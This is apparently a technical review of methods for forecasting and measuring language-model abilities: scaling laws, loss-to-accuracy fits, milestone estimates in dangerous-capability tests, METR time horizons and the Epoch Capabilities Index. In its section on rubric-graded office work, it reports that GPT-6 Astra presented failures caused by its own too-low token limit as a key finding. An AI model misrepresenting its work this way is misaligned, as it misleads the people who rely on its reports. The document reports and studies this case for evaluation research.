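The best evidence for real jumps comes from small models trained on narrow tasks, because researchers can train such models many times and examine their internal workings. The abilities that started the debate appeared on broad benchmarks, in models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, usually trained only once at each size. The small-model experiments show that changing the metric can't remove every jump, but they don't show how many of the well-known jumps in large models are real.

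David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue, according to Berti and colleagues, that scaling curves could never settle whether an ability is emergent. They count an ability as emergent only if the model has developed a simpler internal mechanism that explains its behaviour without reference to all the individual weights. This standard is useful for deciding whether the model's method changed, but it would be a poor one for safety forecasts, because a harmful ability that arrives without warning is dangerous whether or not it comes from a new mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all, and that determining which jumps reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms remains an open problem. Most of the abilities in the original catalogue have never been tested for such changes.

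## Forecasting accuracy from smaller models

Knowing how a large model will score on particular benchmarks would help a developer before paying to train it. The loss of small models is a good guide to the loss of a large one, but their accuracy may still be at chance. A two-stage forecast tries to avoid this problem by predicting the large model's score on a continuous metric, then converting that score into accuracy.

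### From compute to loss to accuracy

The continuous score is usually the loss on the correct answer, in bits per byte. In the loss stage, researchers measure this loss in several small models and fit the usual power law with a floor, *L*(*C*) = *L*<sub>∞</sub> + *AC*<sup>−α</sup>.

In the accuracy stage, they fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the losses and accuracies of the same models.

$$\text{accuracy}(L) = g + \frac{h-g}{1+e^{\,k(L-L_0)}}$$

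Here *g* is the accuracy at very high loss, usually close to chance, and *h* is the ceiling. *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between *g* and *h*, and *k* sets how steep the curve is.

Take an invented four-option benchmark. The loss has a floor of 0.4 bits per byte. The part above the floor is 0.8 at 10²⁰ operations, and it shrinks by 30% with every tenfold increase in compute. The sigmoid has *k* = 10, *L*<sub>0</sub> = 0.75, a bottom of 25% and a ceiling of 100%. For a model trained with 10²³ operations, the loss stage gives 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7³ = 0.674, and the accuracy stage gives

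$$0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1+e^{\,10(0.674-0.75)}} \approx 76\%$$

Suppose the developer has trained only the three smallest models in this table.

| Training compute | Loss (bits per byte) | Accuracy, ceiling 100% | Accuracy, ceiling 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.54 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 10²⁰ | 1.20 | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| 10²¹ | 0.96 | 33.2% | 33.2% |
| 10²² | 0.79 | 54.7% | 47.5% |
| 10²³ | 0.67 | 76.0% | 55.2% |

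The last column comes from a different sigmoid, with a ceiling of 60%, *k* = 10.6 and *L*<sub>0</sub> = 0.85. It fits the three small models just as well, but its forecast for the largest model is 21 points lower. So although the loss can be predictable while accuracy is still near chance, predicting accuracy from the loss requires either some models well above chance or an assumption about the ceiling.

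### Llama 3 and the model ladder

Meta used this method for its 2024 Llama 3 model family. Its researchers predicted the log-probability of the right answers on ARC Challenge from training compute, then converted it into accuracy with a sigmoid. They relied on compute-optimal models, which have the balance of parameters and training tokens that gives the lowest loss for their compute. Finding that balance takes many extra training runs. Earlier that year, Samir Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error over 17 tasks from the loss on general web text.

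Bhagia and colleagues wanted to forecast performance on individual benchmarks without searching for compute-optimal models. They trained a fixed "ladder" of 16 models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and between 20 and 200 training tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models from Ai2, one with 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets combined. The smaller target used about 80 times as much compute as the ladder's largest run. The larger target used about 200 times as much, which is slightly more than GPT-3 used.

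The loss stage has separate terms for parameters, *N*, and tokens, *D*, because a small model trained for a long time can use the same amount of compute as a large one trained briefly.

$$L(N,D) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

This formula fitted the ladder models more closely than compute alone did, but its predictions of the targets' losses were slightly less accurate. For the smaller target, its average error was about 5.2%, against 4.4% for compute alone.

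For the accuracy stage, the researchers used about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to set the upper limit of accuracy, which can't be determined from weak models.

The forecasts missed the true accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, they were within 2 points for both targets. A direct fit from parameters and tokens to accuracy missed by more than 30 points on average. The forecasts were good for such a long extrapolation, though the researchers compared several versions of the method on the same targets. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval results was a stricter test because the company registered it before training finished.

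No intermediate score was best on every benchmark. Using the loss on general web text instead cut the relative error for the smaller target on ARC Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4%, but raised the error for the larger target on MMLU from 0.7% to 5.0%.

### How errors combine

Bhagia and colleagues also measured the error of each stage separately. The table shows the relative errors for the 7-billion-parameter target. It includes BoolQ and WinoGrande, two noisy benchmarks that they left out of their main results.

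| Benchmark | Predicted loss | Accuracy from the true loss | Accuracy from the predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| WinoGrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |
| ARC Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
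| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

If the loss stage is off by *δ* and the sigmoid would be off by *ε* even with the true loss, the final error is roughly

$$\text{slope of the sigmoid} \times \delta + \varepsilon$$

The errors from the two stages can add up or partly cancel. On ARC Challenge they added up, because the loss forecast was too high, which lowered the predicted accuracy, and the sigmoid also gave too low an accuracy. On WinoGrande, the wrong loss gave a much better accuracy forecast than the true loss would have, so the errors must have partly cancelled. A small final error can therefore be luck, and it is worth checking each stage separately before trusting the method on a larger model.

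The slope depends on where the model is on the curve. Ignoring the sign, it is

$$k\,\frac{(\text{accuracy}-g)(h-\text{accuracy})}{h-g}$$

which is largest halfway between the bottom and the ceiling. In the invented example, suppose the forecast loss is 0.04 bits per byte too high. At a true loss of 1.20, this lowers the accuracy forecast by only 0.3 points. At 0.96 it costs 2.5 points, at 0.75 it costs 7.4, and at 0.50 it again costs 2.5. The developer would also expect to need about 2.2 times as much compute to reach 62.5% accuracy.

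Much smaller errors in the measured losses can have the same effect, because extrapolation magnifies them. Here are three power laws for the invented benchmark, each with a different floor. The last column uses the same sigmoid throughout.

| Floor | Loss at 10¹⁹ | Loss at 10²⁰ | Loss at 10²¹ | Forecast loss at 10²³ | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.535 | 1.200 | 0.956 | 0.648 | 80% |
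| 0.4 | 1.543 | 1.200 | 0.960 | 0.674 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 1.554 | 1.200 | 0.965 | 0.705 | 71% |

The curves differ from the middle one by at most 0.011 over the range of the small models, yet the accuracy forecasts span nine points. Noise of about this size occurs in practice. Over the last ten checkpoints of a 1.3-billion-parameter ladder model, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.004 on ARC Challenge and 0.012 on WinoGrande. Averaging over checkpoints and training more small models both help. With real sigmoids, an error in the loss can also affect accuracy less than it does here. On CommonsenseQA, an 11.7% error in the loss led to an error of only 4.2% in accuracy.

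Bhagia and colleagues recommend measuring this noise in advance to see which benchmarks will be hard to forecast. Across the ten benchmarks in the table of errors, noise in the loss correlated at 0.82 with the error of the accuracy stage. But WinoGrande had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest error, and without it the correlation falls to about 0.33. Low noise is therefore only weak evidence that a benchmark will be easy to forecast.

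### Predicting accuracy directly

Krajewski and colleagues argue that forecasts are more accurate without the intermediate score. They rescale accuracy, *Q*, so that chance level becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. Then they fit a power law to the negative logarithm of the rescaled accuracy.

$$Q' = \frac{Q-Q_{\text{random}}}{1-Q_{\text{random}}} \qquad\qquad -\ln Q' = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

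This has the same form as the PassUntil law for pass rates, with compute in place of parameters. It gives an S-shaped curve with two constants to fit. For example, if a model scores 30% on a four-option test, *Q*′ is 0.067 and −ln *Q*′ is 2.71. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln *Q*′, accuracy rises to 44% and then to 63%.

The Apple team trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For the main comparison, they used 20 training tokens per parameter. They fitted each method to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the accuracy of larger runs. They also fitted a broken power law that predicts accuracy directly from compute.

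| Method | Average relative error on larger models | Average R² on the runs used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 2.0% | 0.986 |
| Direct broken power law | 2.7% | 0.993 |
| Two stages, sigmoid | 6.4% | 0.974 |
| Two stages, straight line | 6.7% | 0.943 |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-stage methods' worse extrapolation to compounding errors, and write that these methods often fit the smaller runs better. In the paper's averages, however, both had a lower R² on those runs than either direct method, so a poorer fit may explain part of their disadvantage.

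The averages also seem to cover only five multiple-choice benchmarks. The direct law's errors on ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag average 2.0%, which matches the table, but its errors on all twelve benchmarks average 4.7%. The largest errors were 13.4% on LBPP, a hard programming test, and 9.7% on GSM8K.

The two-stage method did about as well in the ladder experiments, which extrapolated much further. Its average relative error was about 6% over eight benchmarks, for targets with 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest small model, whereas Apple's targets had at most 6.7 times the compute of the runs used for fitting. Although the benchmarks only partly overlapped, Apple probably did not test the strongest possible versions of the two-stage method. Predicting accuracy directly worked well in Apple's experiments but failed badly in the ladder experiments. The shape of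 the curve and the choice of runs to fit seem to matter at least as much as the number of stages.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct law only to runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, because results below that level were noisy. Of the three small models in the invented example, only the largest would qualify, and a single run can't determine the law's two constants. A two-stage forecast could at least predict the loss. The direct law is useful for planning a training run because it forecasts how an ability will improve once it has appeared, but it can't predict the appearance of an ability that small models still lack.

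The law also assumes that accuracy can reach 100%, although some benchmarks contain wrong or ambiguous answers. When the researchers let the ceiling vary, the error fell from 1.9% to 0.3% on PIQA and from 3.7% to 1.0% on HellaSwag, with ceilings of about 90% and 91%. On WinoGrande and on WebQS, a set of factual questions, the fitted ceilings were 78% and 51%, which the researchers consider unlikely to be right. The models used for fitting scored too far below the ceiling to locate it.

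A version with separate terms for parameters and tokens, meant for models with different amounts of training per parameter, was less accurate, with an average error of 6.4%. Forecasting the average over ten benchmarks was easier, with an error of 2.1%, presumably because errors on individual benchmarks partly cancel.

### How often tasks follow a simple trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reached a much less encouraging result. They went back to the models that Gadre and colleagues had trained and, instead of averaging the 46 tasks, checked for each one whether performance, *y*, followed a simple function of the validation loss, *x*.

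$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

Plotting performance against *e*<sup>cx</sup> turns this into a straight line. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed such a line closely. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, fluctuated too much, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

For the same models and answers, the trend also depended on the text used to measure validation loss. On HellaSwag, models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training collection looked better.

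Small differences in set-up also affected whether a trend appeared. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that Gadre's team and the DataDecide project both used. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in DataDecide's, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ showed a trend only in Gadre's results, because the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses.

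### Why the two results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of predictor. Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy from compute within one family of models that shared a training recipe. The 2025 analysis used validation loss, partly to compare models trained on different texts. A model's loss on a text depends on how closely that text resembles its training data, as well as on what the model can do.

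The training data and the tasks differed as well. A quarter of Apple's main training mixture was code and mathematics. Models trained on C4 alone stayed at chance on code and mathematics, and scored more than 10 points above chance on only eight benchmarks. The 46 tasks included some from BIG-bench, where small models often score near chance. Apple removed near-chance runs before fitting, but on a plot of all the results those runs would look flat or noisy.

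The studies also defined success differently. The analysis of 46 tasks counts a task as a failure if performance stays flat and then rises along a sigmoid, because such a curve is hard to extrapolate. The two-stage forecast and Apple's direct law are both designed for that shape. The 39% is therefore the share of tasks with one kind of trend, not the share of forecasts that succeeded. Conversely, Apple's low average error comes from well-known benchmarks on which the models were already clearly above chance.

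These differences could explain much of the gap, but neither paper tested its method on the other's data, so it's hard to say how much. They do not explain the results on CommonsenseQA and BoolQ, which behaved differently in two sets of experiments. Developers should check that a benchmark has followed a predictable trend in their own models before relying on a forecast for it.

### A neural network as the forecaster

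All these methods assume a particular shape for the curve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, instead trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to learn the shapes from past training runs. They used 144 DataDecide runs with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters, evaluated on 66 tasks. NeuNeu takes as input a model's accuracy so far, the compute between measurements, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It predicts accuracy later in the run, with a range of uncertainty.

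In the tests, NeuNeu forecast the rest of a new training run from its first 20%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoids fitted separately to each task. The sigmoids had a large advantage because Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss rather than a prediction of it. But unlike NeuNeu, the sigmoids did not adjust to the new run's accuracy. Their errors roughly quadrupled on model families outside the training data.

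A version of the network given only past accuracies achieved about 90% of the improvement. An existing network for extrapolating learning curves in general was given the same start of the run but did only about as well as the sigmoids, so having that data doesn't explain all of this gain. The token probabilities supplied the remaining 10%. Replacing them with their average gave no benefit over past accuracies alone, which suggests that the average discards useful information about which tokens a model has learned to predict.

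NeuNeu also correctly identified the better of two training runs 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for the sigmoids. Its prediction ranges were meant to contain 80% of the true results and contained 77.6%. It did better than the sigmoids on 13 tasks left out of its training, although the sigmoids had been fitted to those tasks. Its average error on BoolQ was still high, at more than 5 points.

NeuNeu can't forecast a large run until the developer has completed a fifth of it, which makes this a different problem from forecasting a large model from small ones. The forecast may come early enough to stop a disappointing run, but it comes too late to help decide whether to start one. Some of the test runs were for models with up to 12 billion parameters, far larger than any in NeuNeu's training data, but the tests covered only multiple-choice tasks.

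### How well the small models are tuned

Any forecast from small models assumes that they show how the method performs when properly tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that this assumption often fails because of hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. They fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. They could not find a reliable law with 4 or 16 hyperparameter combinations per model size. A law became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

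Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The chance that four random combinations all miss that range is therefore 72% for the smaller model and 27% for the larger one. With 64 combinations, the chance for the smaller model falls to about 0.5%.

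Poor tuning can badly distort a forecast. In the invented example, suppose poor tuning raises the smallest model's loss by 0.1 bits per byte and leaves the other two models' losses unchanged. A power law fitted to the three points now levels off too early, and the accuracy forecast for 10²³ operations falls from 76% to 61%. If the developer had fixed the loss floor at 0.4 instead of fitting it, the same mistake would have made the curve steeper and the forecast too optimistic.

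Small models take little enough compute to tune thoroughly. If the number of training tokens grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 1,000 runs with 34 million, or 65,000 with 4 million. But long extrapolations are risky even with good tuning. The researchers fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The laws' predictions agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because their estimates of the floor varied so much.

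The floor can even determine which of two designs appears better. The researchers compared two positions for normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside a network at a stable size. Placing them before each main component worked better at every scale they trained. The extrapolated curves eventually crossed, putting the other design ahead at larger scales, when each design had its own fitted floor, but not when both shared one.

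The study uses lower loss as a sign of greater ability, but describes this as safe only while the training data stay the same. On several tasks that small models could already do, both network designs had about the same accuracy at a given loss. The method can therefore help a developer choose between network designs but not between datasets.

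## Graded scores for long tasks and frontier models

Token probabilities are less useful for the strongest current models. Many developers don't release them, and releasing them would solve only part of the problem. Frontier models usually write out long reasoning before they answer, so the probability of an answer is a sum over every passage of reasoning the model might write.

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_z P(z \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, z)$$

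When a model reasons before answering, its exact probability of answering correctly is a sum over every reasoning passage it could write, and there are too many to add up. Researchers can instead let the model write one passage and then measure the probability of the correct answer. But a model that has just concluded that the total is 37 will give "37" a probability close to 1, so the measurement adds little to marking the answer right or wrong. Averaging over many passages works better, but it amounts to repeated sampling and has the same limit on how low a success rate it can detect.

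Agents, which are models connected to software that lets them use tools and act many times in a row, are even harder to score. If a task takes 200 actions and any mistake makes the agent fail, an agent that gets 99% of its actions right will succeed 13% of the time, and one that gets 99.5% right will succeed 37% of the time. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, but small improvements still add up over a long task. A reference answer doesn't help much with scoring, because each action changes what the agent sees next.

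In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems to fix. Runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. A model's score from one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt the researchers used, so a reported gain of two or three points may be noise.

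Researchers who want a finer score for such models have to grade the work itself, divide the task into stages, or combine many results on a common scale.

### Partial credit for professional work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that employees of the research group Epoch AI do in their jobs. No model met the standard for an employee on any task, so pass-or-fail marking would have given all six a zero. But when Epoch graded the work by hand, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

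These grades come from a rubric that lists what Epoch expects of a person's work, and the score is the share of items that the model's work satisfies. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% each. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

A rubric score measures progress only if the items are comparable and satisfying more of them brings the work closer to being usable. Hong and colleagues warn against reading a score of 65% as most of the way to automation, because models may have satisfied the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Such work could earn credit for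 running the experiment and presenting the results clearly, even though its main conclusion is wrong.

A model's average can also change between rounds because the tasks changed, even if the model did not. Epoch removed a chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on most first tries. If a model scores 100% on one task and 60% on five others, dropping the solved task lowers its average from 67% to 60%.

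Grading how an agent works, instead of what it produces, can be even less informative. In *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark on analysing biological images, an expert scored the process in 20 runs, and those scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the quality of the results. Five runs whose results scored below 0.1 out of 1 got process scores of 0.74 to 0.82. With only 20 runs, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.4, but the five failures show that sensible-looking steps can lead to a useless result.

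The same benchmark suggests that graded scores often measure how reliably agents do good work. Six agents made three attempts at each task. When only the best attempt counted, five of the six scored within 0.04 of one another, but their worst attempts differed by 0.18.

### Milestones in tests for dangerous abilities

Tests for dangerous abilities often involve long tasks that current models almost never complete. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided such tasks into milestones. For a task with *n* milestones, the estimated success rate is

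$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i)$$

where *M*<sub>i</sub> means that the agent has completed milestone *i*. To measure each of the later rates, the researchers start the agent from a point where the earlier milestones are already complete.

If a task has five milestones and a model has a 20% chance of success at each, its overall success rate is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Researchers who run the whole task 500 times have an 85% chance of seeing no successes. If they instead make 100 attempts at each milestone, they will see about 20 successes at each, and the standard deviation of the overall estimate will be a little under half its value. Measuring each milestone also makes progress visible earlier. If a later model succeeds 40% of the time at each milestone, its overall rate is still only 1%, which a short test of the whole task could easily miss.

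The formula assumes that every successful attempt passes through the same milestones in the same order. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the formula on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete, so that they could compare its estimates with true success rates. They ran 100 attempts at each whole task and 100 at each milestone. In most of the tasks, each step depended on the result of the one before, which should suit the method.

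When a run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone, in order, the measured success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside on seven, and the milestone method consistently underestimated the success rate because agents had reached correct answers by other routes. If an agent completes a task through the milestones 1% of the time and in some other way 9% of the time, the formula gives 1% when the true rate is 10%.

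Phuong and colleagues had a second method for tasks that a model could not complete even in stages. At each step, the model writes several possible actions, sorted by their probability, and an expert picks the first one that looks useful. If the expert picks number *i*<sub>j</sub> on the list at step *j*, the estimated success rate is

$$P(\text{task}) \approx \prod_j \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}$$

Even if the expert always picks the first action, each step halves the estimate. A model that would always complete a ten-step task without help therefore gets an estimated success rate of about 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were always too low and had little relation to the true success rates.

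Both methods tend to underestimate an agent's ability, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test. This bias may grow as the results start to matter, because more capable models will probably find more routes that the test's designers did not expect. Milestones are still useful for showing where an agent gets stuck.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, puts success on long tasks on a single scale by comparing it with how long the tasks take people. The difficulty of a task is the time that a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR runs an agent about six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

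$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The table uses an invented *β* of 0.6.

| Human time for the task | Success rate, 4-hour horizon | Success rate, 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 65% |
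| 16 hours | 23% | 35% |

Someone who tested only 16-hour tasks would see success rise from 23% to 35%, while the horizon would double. The horizon also depends heavily on the required reliability. Here, a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours has an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes and a 99% horizon of just over a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

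The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unsupervised, and it doesn't give the chance of success on any particular task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's time-horizon method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the data for 26 models. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere it increased roughly as METR assumes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady improvement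 in models could look like a sudden jump as their horizons pass through the 2-to-30-minute range.

The human times are uncertain too. METR usually averages the times of people who completed the task, leaving out those who failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't alter the trend.

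### Running out of long tasks

A model's horizon is hard to measure when few tasks are long enough for the model to fail. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people 8 hours or more. With 31 independent tasks, the standard error of a 50% success rate is 9 percentage points. In the example above, doubling the horizon raises success by at most 15 points, so a 9-point error equals more than half a doubling.

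In practice the uncertainty was larger. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. Even among older models, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticises this overlap because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously better.

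*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test that METR released on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

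The new test also includes work that requires judgement, and models did much worse on it. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Horizons measured on benchmarks may therefore greatly exceed those on everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes. The size of this gap is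 uncertain, because Naam extrapolated the benchmark horizons from another index, and the companies' internal tasks may include some that nobody could complete. But its direction is consistent with METR's finding that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it.

The time horizon is also a less continuous metric than it looks, because METR reduces each attempt to a success or a failure before fitting the curve. In a survey of capability metrics, METR (2026) describes a continuous version for tasks with a graded score. It finds how long a person would need to reach the agent's score:

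$$\text{human-equivalent time} = s_H^{-1}\big(s_A(\bar x_A)\big)$$

Here *s*<sub>H</sub> and *s*<sub>A</sub> give the scores that a person and an agent reach for a given amount of time or money, and *x̄*<sub>A</sub> is what the agent spends. If people score 40 points after two hours and 60 after eight, an agent that scores 55 fails an eight-hour test, but the continuous version credits it with about six hours of human work. It gets much more information from each task, but it requires measuring people's scores at many points in time, and on some tasks the score doesn't rise until the work is finished.

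An agent's score also depends on its token budget. The UK's AI Security Institute found that without a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, success rates on its tests were too high to calculate a time horizon. Comparisons over time therefore need either a fixed budget or a separate score for each budget.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs no human times. It combines scores from many benchmarks, even if no model has taken all of them. Anson Ho and colleagues developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It treats the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

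$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where *C*<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, *D*<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty and *α*<sub>b</sub> sets how fast scores rise with capability. The approach comes from educational testing, where, as Epoch AI explains, it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results together. If two models have no benchmark in common, the fit can still compare them through other models that share a benchmark with each.

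*A benchmark is a sensor* gives a simplified example using the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. A score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. These numbers correspond to a slope *α* of about 0.20, so each extra index point raises the score by about 5 percentage points near 50%, but only about 1 near 95%. The same noise of about 4 percentage points in the benchmark score therefore causes five times as much uncertainty in the index at 95% as at 50%. The uncertainty is just as large at a score of 5%.

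Rescaling scores near 100% doesn't add information, so distinguishing the best models requires harder questions or many more of them. METR's survey mentions the "number of nines", −log₁₀(1 − *p*), which is 1 for a success rate *p* of 90% and 2 for 99%. This scale shows that going from 98% to 99.8% cuts errors tenfold. But on a 50-question test, a single answer separates 98%, or 1.7 nines, from a perfect score, which has infinitely many.

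Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch had just changed its statistical method so that it could directly state the uncertainty in such comparisons. It estimated a 99% probability that Astra was more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability that it was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

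### What equal steps on an index mean

People often use these scales to say that progress is speeding up, which assumes that one point means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. The logistic formula does give the ECI's units a meaning, because each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. But this holds only if the formula is right, and even then, equal steps in ECI may not be equal gains in general ability.

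Suppose an index gives the best models of three successive years scores of 100, 110 and 120, so that progress looks steady. Squaring every score keeps the models in the same order, but the yearly gains become 2,100 and 2,300, so progress appears to accelerate. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the choice of scale, even when the ranking stays the same. The older dispute about metrics and jumps raised the same issue.

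A smooth index also doesn't show which task models will solve next. When GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, an earlier value than the 169 above, it scored 170 on maths but only 164 on software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Fable 5.1 a software score of 167, although its overall score was lower than Astra's. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the index but still differed by 17 points on Epoch's office tasks.

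Predictions for single benchmarks can be off by a similar amount. On the simplified FrontierMath curve, an ECI of 169 implies a score of about 82% on the hardest tier, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98%. The curve is rough, and OpenAI may have tested the model under different conditions, but some error is unavoidable when a single number represents a model that is better at maths than at other things.

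### Forecasts and outcomes

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened since. He had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

The shape of the curve partly explains why the miss was so large. With the slope from the simplified example, the difference between 32% and 94% is about 17 index points, more than three times the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. That is a large error in estimating progress, but on a much harder benchmark it would have meant a score of 3% instead of 0.1%, and few people would have noticed. Percentage forecasts are least reliable where the curve is steepest, as was the case for the two-stage forecasts from smaller training runs.

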